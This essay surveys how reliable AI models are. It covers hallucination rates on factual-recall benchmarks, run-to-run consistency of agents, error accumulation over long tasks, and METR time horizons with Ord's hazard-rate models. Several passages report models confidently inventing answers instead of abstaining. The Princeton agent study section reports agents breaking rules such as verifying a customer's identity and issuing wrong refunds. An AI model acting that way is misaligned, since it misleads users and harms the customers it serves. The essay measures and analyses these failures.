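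This makes it hard to use such tests to find the lowest error rate that models can reach. Artificial Analysis has another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grade the answers. If the grader misjudged one answer in a hundred, that could account for half of Argon's remaining errors. An error rate that seems stuck at 1% or 2% may reflect flaws in the test as much as the model's own mistakes.

OpenAI's newest models have not followed the same trend as Google's. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports conditional rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both from November. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is nine points higher than that of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on the same version. Each rate is based on about a thousand questions, so chance alone would rarely produce such a gap.

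The rise does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra gives more false answers. Only Claude Fable 5.2 now has higher accuracy on the test. If GPT-6.2 Astra has at least matched Fable 5.1's 68%, it answers at most 19% of all questions wrongly, roughly the same share as GPT-6 Astra did on the older questions. It would then answer more questions correctly than its predecessor and abstain less often on the rest.

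Developers now have a modest reason to reduce guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) also publishes an overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, in which accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of a model's score and one minus the conditional rate counts for 5%. Cutting the conditional rate from 50% to 4% adds 2.3 points to the score. The top two models were one point apart when the current edition appeared in October.

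### Long conversations and web search

AA-Omniscience tests how well models recall isolated facts. People more often hold a conversation with a model, ask for explanations with sources, and let it search the web. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in a way closer to this kind of use, starting from 950 questions about legal cases, medical guidelines, research questions and programming.

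A second language model plays the user and writes a follow-up question after each of the model's first two replies, so every conversation has three rounds. A mistake in an early reply can therefore lead to more mistakes later. If the model invents a court case in its first reply and the next question is about what the judge decided, the model has to correct the mistake or invent a judgment too. Fan and colleagues note that hallucination gets worse as a conversation grows longer.

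The model must cite a source for each factual statement. An automatic judge then searches the web repeatedly and reads the full text of the results to check whether the evidence supports each statement. This test is stricter than short-answer tests because a true statement can fail if its citation does not support it. The resulting rate differs from both the overall error rate and the conditional rate, and it cannot be compared with the figures from AA-Omniscience.

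The best system in the published results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated in about 30% of cases, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. Without search, Opus 4.5's rate was about 60%. GPT-5.2 Thinking, a reasoning model from OpenAI, had a rate of 38.2% with search.

Search therefore halved Opus 4.5's hallucination rate, but the rate remained high. A model that finds the right page can still misread it or cite it for a claim it doesn't support. The HalluHard figures are good evidence that search did not eliminate hallucination in the models tested, which date from late 2025. Several generations have appeared since, so the figures are weak evidence of how often today's best models hallucinate when they can search.

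### Generation, size and reasoning effort

Comparing right and wrong answers shows the trend more clearly than any single rate. The table shows the change in each, per hundred questions, from one model to another. All eight entries are reasoning models.

| From | To | Test | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | o3 | PersonQA | +12 | +17 |
| o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | SimpleQA | −2 | −49 |
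| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | AA-Omniscience, first version | +4 | −19 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon | AA-Omniscience 1.1 | +10 | +2.5 |

The third row comes from Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which reports that the conditional rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. The overall error rate fell from about 38% to 19%. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol well after its researchers had explained why models guess, and that model still guessed wrongly on nine in ten of the questions it could not answer correctly.

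The rate of invented facts has not fallen steadily with each release. It fell sharply between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, was very high again in GPT-5.6 Sol (on a harder test), halved in GPT-6 Astra, and rose somewhat in GPT-6.2 Astra on the conditional measure. A structural limit would not produce this pattern, because error rates near a fixed floor should change little between models. It fits better with developers giving abstention more weight in some models than in others.

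A cautious model withholds some answers that would have been right. On the first version of AA-Omniscience, Google's Argon answered 5 fewer questions in every hundred correctly than the company's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Carbon, a later Google model, regained accuracy without returning to wholesale guessing. About four in five of the additional answers it gave compared with Argon were right, whereas most of o3's additional answers compared with o1 had been wrong. Carbon seems to have learned more facts and to be fairly good at identifying which questions it can answer correctly.

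Models' knowledge has grown more slowly and steadily. On the first version of the test, GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, GPT-5.6 Sol about 59% and GPT-6 Astra 63%. The best models still cannot correctly answer about three in ten of the current questions, as one would expect from the theorems about rare facts. Training can teach a model to admit that it doesn't know an answer, instead of inventing one, much faster than it can teach the model the answer.

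Size seems to affect mainly how much a model knows. The small o4-mini got far fewer questions right than o3, but on PersonQA its conditional rate was slightly lower. OpenAI's cheaper Sol models also had conditional rates close to those of the Astra models. GPT-6.1 Sol was at 54% against GPT-6 Astra's 51%, and GPT-6.2 Sol was at 55% against GPT-6.2 Astra's 59%. If larger models were naturally better at recognizing gaps in their knowledge, the Sol models should have had higher rates in both comparisons.

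Reasoning effort is how much reasoning a user or developer allows a model to do before it answers. Increasing it beyond an already high setting makes little difference to how many facts a model gets right. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 68% at its highest setting and 67% at the one below. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66% at its second-highest setting and about 65% at its highest, a figure inferred from its other published results. Longer reasoning helps when a model can work out the answer, as DeepSeek-R1 did when it spelled out a word to count its letters, but it cannot recover a fact the model never stored, such as a person's birthday.

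Longer reasoning might still help a model recognize that it is unsure, or it might make the model more likely to settle on a plausible guess. Accuracy figures cannot show which of these happens. The results do show that training a model to reason does not necessarily make it invent facts. Argon and Fable 5.1 both reason at length, but when they lack the right answer, one states a falsehood about 4% of the time and the other about 69%.

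## Can models give the right answer every time they are asked?

In most tests of factual recall, a model answers each question only once, so its average score does not show whether it would get the same questions right a second time. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer's screen, the small model GPT-5 mini completed 52.5% of 278 tasks on each of two runs. But 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome between runs, with new failures offsetting new successes.

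Suppose a model completes a task 90% of the time and its attempts are independent. Its pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds, is 99.99%. Its pass^4, the chance that all four succeed, is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Kelly and colleagues trace pass@k to a 2021 paper on models that write code, and pass^k to tau-bench, a test that Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024.

In tau-bench, an agent handles customer service requests by exchanging messages with a simulated customer, consulting a database, and issuing refunds or changing bookings. Consistency matters in this work because two customers with the same claim should get the same decision. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an airline whose agent approves a refund on three of five tries and refuses it on the other two risks its reputation and a lawsuit.

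A model's average accuracy over many tasks limits its pass^4, the average chance that it gets a task right in all four attempts. At an average accuracy of 90%, pass^4 can be as low as 66%, if the model is equally likely to fail at every task, or as high as 90%, if it always fails at the same tasks and never at the others. At 99%, the range is 96% to 99%, so higher accuracy leaves less room for inconsistency. Such a model still fails at least once in four attempts on between 1% and nearly 4% of tasks.

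### Sixteen right answers out of sixteen

*Humanity's First Exam*, which researchers at Google DeepMind and other parts of Google published in November 2026, has 544 easy questions in 136 families of four. Each family contains an original question and three variants that require the same skill but may have different answers. In one family, the original question is to name the color of the second letter in every word in a picture of colored lettering. One variant uses a new picture and is about the third letter instead. Nearly six in ten questions include a picture. The models had no tools, such as web search or code execution.

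Each model answered every question six times. If *c* of the six answers were right, the question's score is

pass^4 = *c*(*c* − 1)(*c* − 2)(*c* − 3) ÷ (6 × 5 × 4 × 3).

Each question's score is the chance that four of its six answers, picked at random, are all right. The score is 1 if all six answers are right, 1/3 if five are, 1/15 if four are, and 0 if three or fewer are. A family's score is the product of its four questions' scores, and a model's result is the average over all 136 families. If just one of a family's 24 answers is wrong, the family's score falls from 1 to 1/3.

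| Model | Single tries | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

The weakest of the 18 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, was right on 69% of single tries but had a family score of 19%. Large drops are expected because a model must get all 16 answers right to succeed. If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, its family score would be 0.978¹⁶, or 70%.

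GPT-6.2 Astra's actual score is much higher because most of its errors are on the same few questions. The published percentages imply that it missed 11 questions on all six tries, which accounts for 66 of its 73 wrong answers. If a user repeats a question, this model will nearly always be right again or wrong again. Across all 18 models, by contrast, repeated and occasional misses contribute about equally to the shortfall.

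The leading models are less consistent from one variant to the next. When one of the top 12 models made a mistake in a family of four questions, it usually answered the other three correctly on every try. A model that lacked the skill altogether would have missed those too. Different models also tend to fail the same question. Fifteen of the 18 models got one spatial puzzle wrong at least once, but models rarely missed its three variants. Something in that puzzle's picture or wording must be unusually hard. Kelly and colleagues reviewed the puzzle and found it clear, but they acknowledge that some ambiguous questions may remain in the test.

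### Questions that models had already failed

The test includes only questions that some model had already got wrong, so its scores are not error rates for ordinary easy questions. The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models available in mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. They kept a variant only if it caused at least one failure among a panel of seven models.

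The effect on the scores could be large. If the panel had answered nine in ten candidate questions without a mistake, and GPT-6.2 Astra would also have answered those questions correctly, then its error rate of 2.2% on the test would correspond to 0.2% on all the candidates, or one more nine of reliability.

Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that they measured reliability on questions chosen to expose weaknesses. They point out that 16 of the 18 models came out after they had finished collecting questions, so those models were not on the panels. But the tested models' answers did influence a later stage, when they removed faulty questions and cut each family from five questions to four. If no variant had been flagged as faulty, they dropped the one that models got right most often. Models also share weaknesses, so newer models are more likely to get a question wrong if older ones did.

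The researchers also had four people attempt each original question with pen and paper, and kept only the questions that at least three of them solved. On these, a single person was right 91% of the time. Twelve of the 18 models did better than that on single tries across the whole test. People were weakest at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and strong at counting objects, which models did badly. When one question referred to an event that never happened, three of the four people answered with the name of a real treaty.

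Nobody asked the same people to answer all four versions of a question four times each, so there is no human family score to compare with GPT-6.2 Astra's 92%. The model's score is therefore not evidence that it is less dependable than a person at such tasks.

### Pictures and reasoning effort

About 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception errors, such as misjudging a direction or miscounting objects. Many were nearly right, with a count off by one or one wrong item in a list. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models being tested, assigned these causes. Gemini 4 Carbon, as a second judge, agreed on 84% of cases.

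More reasoning made several models much more consistent. GPT-6.2 Astra's family score was 74% at its low reasoning setting and 92% at its highest. At both settings, it answered 97.9% of questions correctly at least once in four tries (pass@4), but the share it answered correctly all four times (pass^4) rose from 90.7% to 97.5%. The added reasoning was short, with the average length rising from 14 tokens to about 200.

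The benefit of higher effort depends on the kind of question. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its family score rose from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual questions. Writing out the steps can help a model catch a slip in a calculation, but it cannot recover a detail the model misread in the picture. Gemini 4 Neon did not improve overall with higher effort, perhaps because its low setting already involved a good deal of reasoning.

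### Twelve measures for agents

Agents have to do more than answer single questions. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models on two sets of agent tasks. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The first set was GAIA, which has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. The second was 26 airline tasks from tau-bench. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.

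Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers turned off the random choice between fragments of text in models that allowed it. In further runs, they reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data or made tools fail at random.

The twelve measures calculated from these runs fall into four groups. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same outcome, takes the same steps and uses the same resources each time. Robustness is how well it handles faults, new formats and rewording. Predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its results, and safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm follows.

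For outcome consistency, let *T* be the number of tasks and *p* the share of runs on which the agent completes a given task. The measure is

outcome consistency = (1/*T*) × the sum over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)².

The table shows what one task contributes at different success rates, with pass^4 and pass@4 for comparison.

| Success rate | Outcome consistency | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.01% | 34% |
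| 50% | 0 | 6% | 94% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 66% | 99.99% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 96% | almost 100% |

A task contributes 0 to the measure if the agent is equally likely to succeed or fail, and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. With only five runs per task, the measure comes out somewhat too high, so a task with equal odds would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

Calibration improved noticeably in the newer models, especially Anthropic's. Recent models also broke far fewer rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity. Wrong refunds and charges remained the most common violation. Most models performed well when a tool failed or a date format changed, but many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

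Outcome consistency remained low and improved little. Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates its successes from its failures. It generally rose on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A well-calibrated model can still discriminate badly. If it is right 70% of the time and its confidence is always 70%, that confidence is accurate on average but doesn't indicate which answers to check.

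Over the 24 months, the overall score, which leaves out safety, rose moderately on tau-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that tau-bench's more structured tasks make consistent behavior easier, but say that task difficulty or the way they ran the tests may also contribute.

### How much the slow progress shows

Some of the lag comes from the measure. For example, an old model might always complete 30 of 100 tasks and never complete the other 70, while its successor always completes 60, completes 30 half the time and never completes the last 10. Accuracy rises from 30% to 75%, and the new model is at least as good as the old one at every task. But outcome consistency falls from 1 to 0.7, because 30 tasks that always failed now succeed half the time. Pass^4 more than doubles, from 30% to 62%.

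Progress on hard tasks can therefore lower outcome consistency before raising it. This may help explain why smaller models in the Princeton study were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues offer another explanation, that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs.

The overall score also counts variation that may do no harm. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), a study of 1,140 runs by six models, agents usually chose the same tools in the same order but varied the details they entered. Variation in the choice and order of tools predicted failure, but variation in the details did not. The Princeton researchers found less stable ordering in their own tests. They accept that some users will value an agent that tries different approaches, and suggest that those users leave this kind of variation out of the score.

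Small gains are also hard to detect in small studies. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes work by Bjarnason and colleagues on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Detecting a gain of two percentage points in accuracy would take about nine runs of the whole set, or 4,500 attempts. Detecting a gain of one point would take about 36 runs. On tau-bench, each model in the Princeton study made 130 attempts under standard conditions, which is enough to detect a large change but not a small improvement.

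Rabanser and colleagues list further limits of their study. They used only two sets of tasks and one agent program for each, and a language model judged the safety violations. They also removed most of the randomness from sampling, which may have made agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. By contrast, the effect of newly solvable tasks on outcome consistency makes agents look less reliable than they are.

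### Would enough accuracy make consistency redundant?

The Princeton researchers also answer the objection that developers could get reliability just by pursuing accuracy, since a model that is always right is always consistent. They reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy, which no model has reached on realistic agent tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve. Below perfect accuracy, two equally accurate models can differ in how easily a user can predict which tasks they will fail.

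This reply shows that someone choosing a model today needs to know more than its accuracy. But the case for longer timelines requires that consistency stay low as accuracy rises, which the reply does not show. The bounds on pass^4 show that the objection comes closer to being true well before accuracy is perfect. Outcome consistency is bounded in a similar way, since it cannot fall below 0.64 at an average accuracy of 90% or below 0.96 at 99%. The remaining concern is about work that needs several nines of reliability, where a model that fails on 4% of repeated tasks is much worse than one that fails on 1%.

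### Repeated errors and random ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked directly at the mix of repeated and random errors. Their study, from a research fellowship run by Anthropic, asked whether advanced AI is more likely to fail by pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They used a standard formula from statistics,

error = bias² + variance,

where bias is the error in a model's average answer over many runs and variance is the scatter of the runs around that average. Incoherence is their name for variance as a share of the total error. They tested several models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs of each.

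Incoherence rose with the number of reasoning steps or actions a model took. This was partly because harder questions need more steps, but the pattern also held within a single question. When the researchers split each question's runs at the median length, the longer runs were more incoherent than the shorter ones, though the two groups had similar accuracy.

This may not conflict with *Humanity's First Exam*, where more reasoning helped. Hägele and colleagues also found that a larger reasoning budget made most models slightly less incoherent. An unusually long chain of reasoning may be a sign that the task is hard for the model.

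Larger models did not always have lower incoherence, which is the share of a model's error that is random. In the Qwen3 family, incoherence fell with size on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, although the rise was noisy. Random error can fall even as its share of the total rises. If a model's total error falls from 40 units to 10 while the random part falls from 10 to 5, incoherence doubles from 25% to 50%, even though random error has halved. In the Qwen3 tests, total error fell with size, and fastest on the hardest questions.

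Asking a model several times helps more when its errors vary between tries than when they repeat. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in a set of hard science problems and averaged them in groups. Averaging *n* answers cut the variance to about 1/*n* but did not change the bias. A majority vote would change very little for GPT-6.2 Astra on easy questions, where nine in ten errors repeat on every try. Asking again also can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as sending the wrong email.

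### Does consistency lag accuracy or follow it?

The newest models in the Princeton study date from about when GPT-5.5 came out, and models have since become much more consistent on easy questions. The difference between pass@4 and pass^4 shows how much a model's results vary between tries at the same question. This table gives that difference for six models that Kelly and colleagues tested, none of which was in either original panel.

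| Model | Single tries | pass@4 minus pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.3% | 9.0 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.2% | 9.6 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 6.4 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 3.8 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 3.1 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 0.4 points |

The gap mostly narrows as accuracy rises, but accuracy does not fully determine it. The gap was 16 points for GPT-5.6 Terra and 9 points for Claude Opus 5, though the two models were about equally accurate.

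Agents can be just as steady on short tasks. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports five runs of GPT-6 Astra on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a test in which an agent uses ordinary desktop programs. GPT-6 Astra completed 42 tasks on all five runs, two on four runs and six on none, for an average accuracy of 87.2%. If the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, that accuracy would have meant completing 50% of the tasks on all five runs, but GPT-6 Astra completed 84%. Its outcome consistency was 0.97 by the Princeton formula. Its methods varied even on tasks it always completed. For example, it cleaned up a spreadsheet of film titles on every run, sometimes in two rounds of actions and sometimes in seven.

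GPT-6 Astra was far less dependable on harder work. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tests agents on software engineering tasks that experts wrote for unfamiliar code. Over five runs, GPT-6 Astra earned full credit at least once on 36 tasks and every time on only 15. Claude Opus 5.5 did so at least once on 47 tasks and every time on 9. Opus 5.5 was less consistent, though a higher share of its runs earned full credit (26.6% against 23.4%). For work this difficult, someone who can test several attempts and keep the best is better off with Opus 5.5, while someone who gets only one attempt may prefer GPT-6 Astra.

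The evidence suggests that models become more consistent at a given kind of task as they become more accurate at it. The first models that can do a task usually complete it only some of the time. Later models complete it nearly every time and are inconsistent on harder tasks instead. This is evidence against a fixed limit on consistency, at least for short tasks. It also gives some support to longer timelines, because a new model's most impressive abilities are often its least dependable. A forecaster who expects a job to be automated as soon as a model first succeeds at it will probably pick too early a date.

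## Do small errors add up over long tasks?

A model that rarely makes a mistake can still fail at most long jobs. Suppose each step of a task has an independent probability *p* of going right, and a single wrong step ruins the result. The chance of completing *n* steps is then *p*ⁿ. A model would complete 100 steps 37% of the time if *p* is 99%, and 90% of the time if *p* is 99.9%. A research project can take thousands of steps, so even a small error rate per step could make success unlikely.

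By the same formula, the longest task that a model can complete with a chosen probability *s* is ln *s* ÷ ln *p* steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with 50% probability | Steps completed with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% lets it complete tasks about ten times longer with the same chance of success, and each additional nine multiplies that length by about ten again. Pessimists can therefore point out that a small error rate ruins a long task, while optimists can use the same arithmetic to argue that a small improvement in accuracy greatly extends what a model can finish.

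### LeCun's argument against word-by-word generation

Yann LeCun used this arithmetic to make a pessimistic case in March 2023, in slides for a debate at New York University. One slide was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed." "Autoregressive" means that the models write one fragment after another. If every fragment has a chance *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of *n* fragments is right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, a 1,000-fragment answer would be right 37% of the time, and a 10,000-fragment answer about once in 22,000 tries.

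Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that this kind of calculation assumes that accuracy is independent and constant from step to step, and that the model never corrects itself. Reasoning models often break the second assumption by going back and correcting a wrong step. Their success on a long task then depends on the rate of uncorrected errors, which can be far lower than the rate at which they make errors.

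How much fixing errors helps depends on when the model can fix them. If a model errs on 1% of steps, immediately fixes 90% of those errors and can never fix the rest, its effective error rate is 0.1%. It then completes a 100-step task 90% of the time, compared with 37% if it fixed none. Its chance of success still shrinks exponentially as the task gets longer, but at a tenth of the rate.

If an old mistake can be fixed at any later point, the exponential decline disappears. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of going off course at each step and, once off course, a 20% chance per step of finding and undoing the mistake. The chance that it is on course settles at 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%, and is the same after 10,000 steps as after 100. Errors still add up if the agent never notices them or cannot undo them, as with a payment to the wrong person.

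A programming agent has many chances to notice its errors, because it can run the code and see what breaks. LeCun's argument is stronger for work that gives no such feedback. It does not establish a general limit on language models, because the rate of unrepaired errors cannot be derived from the argument and has to be measured.

### How METR measures the length of a task

The best-known measurements are METR's time horizons. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It usually measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For tasks without reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

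An AI agent then attempts each task, normally in six separate runs, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*T*)^β),

where *t* is the human time and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is *T*, the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

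A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long an agent can work before it fails. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon may not be able to do two hours of an experienced employee's work, because the people METR times come to each task without background knowledge, as a new hire would, and the tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check.

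### The latest horizons

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a 50% horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes. GPT-5, from August 2025, had horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. The 50% horizon was 4.6 times the 80% horizon for o3 and 5.5 times for GPT-5. By November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data. Its performance at 80% was only average for its time, so the gap had probably widened.

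METR published its newest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which describes a new set of tests that includes much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), citing a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If the 50% horizon is about 40 hours and is still around five times the 80% horizon, such a model can do a full day's work with 80% reliability, though this is inferred from older models rather than measured.

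The horizon's growth has also sped up. METR's original March 2025 paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or about 7 times a year, and Faisal gives 3.6 months for the latest models, or about 10 times a year. If the rate of unrepaired errors per hour of work had stopped falling, the horizon would have stopped growing too, and there is no sign of that on METR's tasks.

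The horizons are much less certain than the trend. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the tests it used until mid-2026, because the best models could complete nearly all the tasks. Understanding AI reported that the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours. The new tests contain longer tasks, but Faisal says most of the times given for humans to complete them are estimates. Even for the older tests, METR had measured human times for only 5 of 31 long tasks.

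ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with the uncertainty in human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If all the human times were off by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 up or down. The trend could still be biased if METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

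METR does not publish a 99% horizon. To measure one, it would need many more very short tasks, which are hard to design and time. A few broken tasks could also distort the result, since a 99% success rate allows only one failure in a hundred. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. But the pace of growth does not show how short the 99% horizon is now.

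### The half-life model

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple way to estimate horizons that METR cannot measure. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, counted in the time a person would take. This chance is the hazard rate. A constant hazard rate makes success decline in the same way as a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon *T* is the agent's half-life:

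probability of success = 0.5^(*t*/*T*).

An agent with a one-hour half-life completes a two-hour task 25% of the time and a four-hour task 6% of the time. If it has worked for an hour without a fatal error, its chance of getting through the next hour without one is still 50%, because under this model the rate of fatal errors stays constant throughout the task.

Taking logarithms gives the horizon at any success rate *s*:

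horizon at *s* = *T* × ln *s* ÷ ln 0.5.

The 80% horizon is about a third of the half-life, because ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 is 0.32. The 99% horizon is 1/69 of the half-life, and the 99.9% horizon is 1/693. GPT-5's half-life is 137 minutes, so its horizon would be 44 minutes at 80% success, two minutes at 99% and 12 seconds at 99.9%.

Ord found that this one-parameter model fitted METR's early data well. However, it overestimates how often agents succeed on short tasks. It predicts an 80% horizon of 30 minutes for o3 and 44 minutes for GPT-5, while METR's curves give 20 and 25 minutes.

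### A hazard rate that falls

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull distribution, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts. It adds one number, *k*, to the half-life model:

probability of success = 0.5^((*t*/*T*)^*k*).

The hazard rate is constant if *k* is 1, rises over time if *k* is above 1 (as it does for a part that wears out), and falls over time if *k* is below 1. Every AI model in the data had a *k* below 1, and most were near 0.6.

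Compared with a constant hazard rate, a falling one raises the success rate on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and lowers it on shorter ones. At ten times the horizon, the success rate is 0.1% with a constant hazard rate and 6% with *k* = 0.6. But a falling rate makes high reliability harder to reach, because that requires tasks shorter than the horizon. The table shows this for a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

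| Success required | Constant rate: share of 50% horizon | Constant rate: task length | *k* = 0.6: share of 50% horizon | *k* = 0.6: task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 13 hours | 1/7 | 6 hours |
| 90% | 1/7 | 6 hours | 1/23 | 1.7 hours |
| 99% | 1/69 | 35 minutes | 1/1,160 | 2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 3.5 minutes | 1/54,000 | 3 seconds |

The lower rows are extrapolations. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull does, but the two give very different estimates where failures are rare. Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the one METR's curve implies. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that the 99% horizon is "deeply uncertain." Any estimate of a current model's 99% horizon to within a factor of ten depends on which curve is used.

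As models improved, *k* hardly changed. They improved because their hazard rate fell by the same proportion at every task length. If that continues, the 99% horizon will double as often as the 50% horizon, and requiring higher reliability will delay automation by a fixed time instead of a growing one.

People had a *k* of about 0.37 on the same tasks. A person would do worse than an AI agent with the same 50% horizon on very short tasks, and better on very long ones. At ten times the horizon, the person would succeed about 20% of the time and the agent 6%. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a *k* closer to the human value, because its 50% horizon was long but its 80% horizon was ordinary. The fit did not show this, which puzzled him, and he suggested that the data for any single model may be too noisy.

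### Do agents get steadier, or are some tasks just easier?

A falling hazard rate might mean that an agent handles a task better as it works on it. It could also arise because tasks differ in difficulty, even if the hazard rate within each task is constant. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 50% chance of a fatal error per hour and the other half a 5% chance. In the first hour, 27.5% of runs fail. By the start of the fourth hour, most runs of the hard tasks have failed and most of the surviving runs are on easy ones, so only about 11% of the surviving runs fail in that hour.

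METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that such differences matter a great deal. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, GPT-5 would have succeeded on all six runs for only one task in 64. Most of its failures at this length therefore came from particular tasks it could not do, rather than from slips that could have happened on any task. Fewer slips would help with the mixed third, but the tasks it always failed called for greater ability.

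The time a task takes a human is also a poor measure of how many chances an AI has to make an error. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. So raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

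If errors simply built up minute by minute, a 30-minute task would be much harder than a 2-minute one. An agent with a half-life of 30 minutes would complete the shorter task 95% of the time and the longer one 50%. Fithian's result does not fit this pattern. The half-life model is still a useful summary of how success falls with task length, but it is weak evidence that accumulating errors are the cause.

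### Keeping a running total

To isolate how small errors accumulate, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn they supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. They told the models to answer without writing out any working.

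Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, had an even chance of making a mistake within 15 turns. Larger models went much longer without a mistake than smaller ones, although both had the knowledge and the plan they needed. A test of single additions would have shown almost no difference between them.

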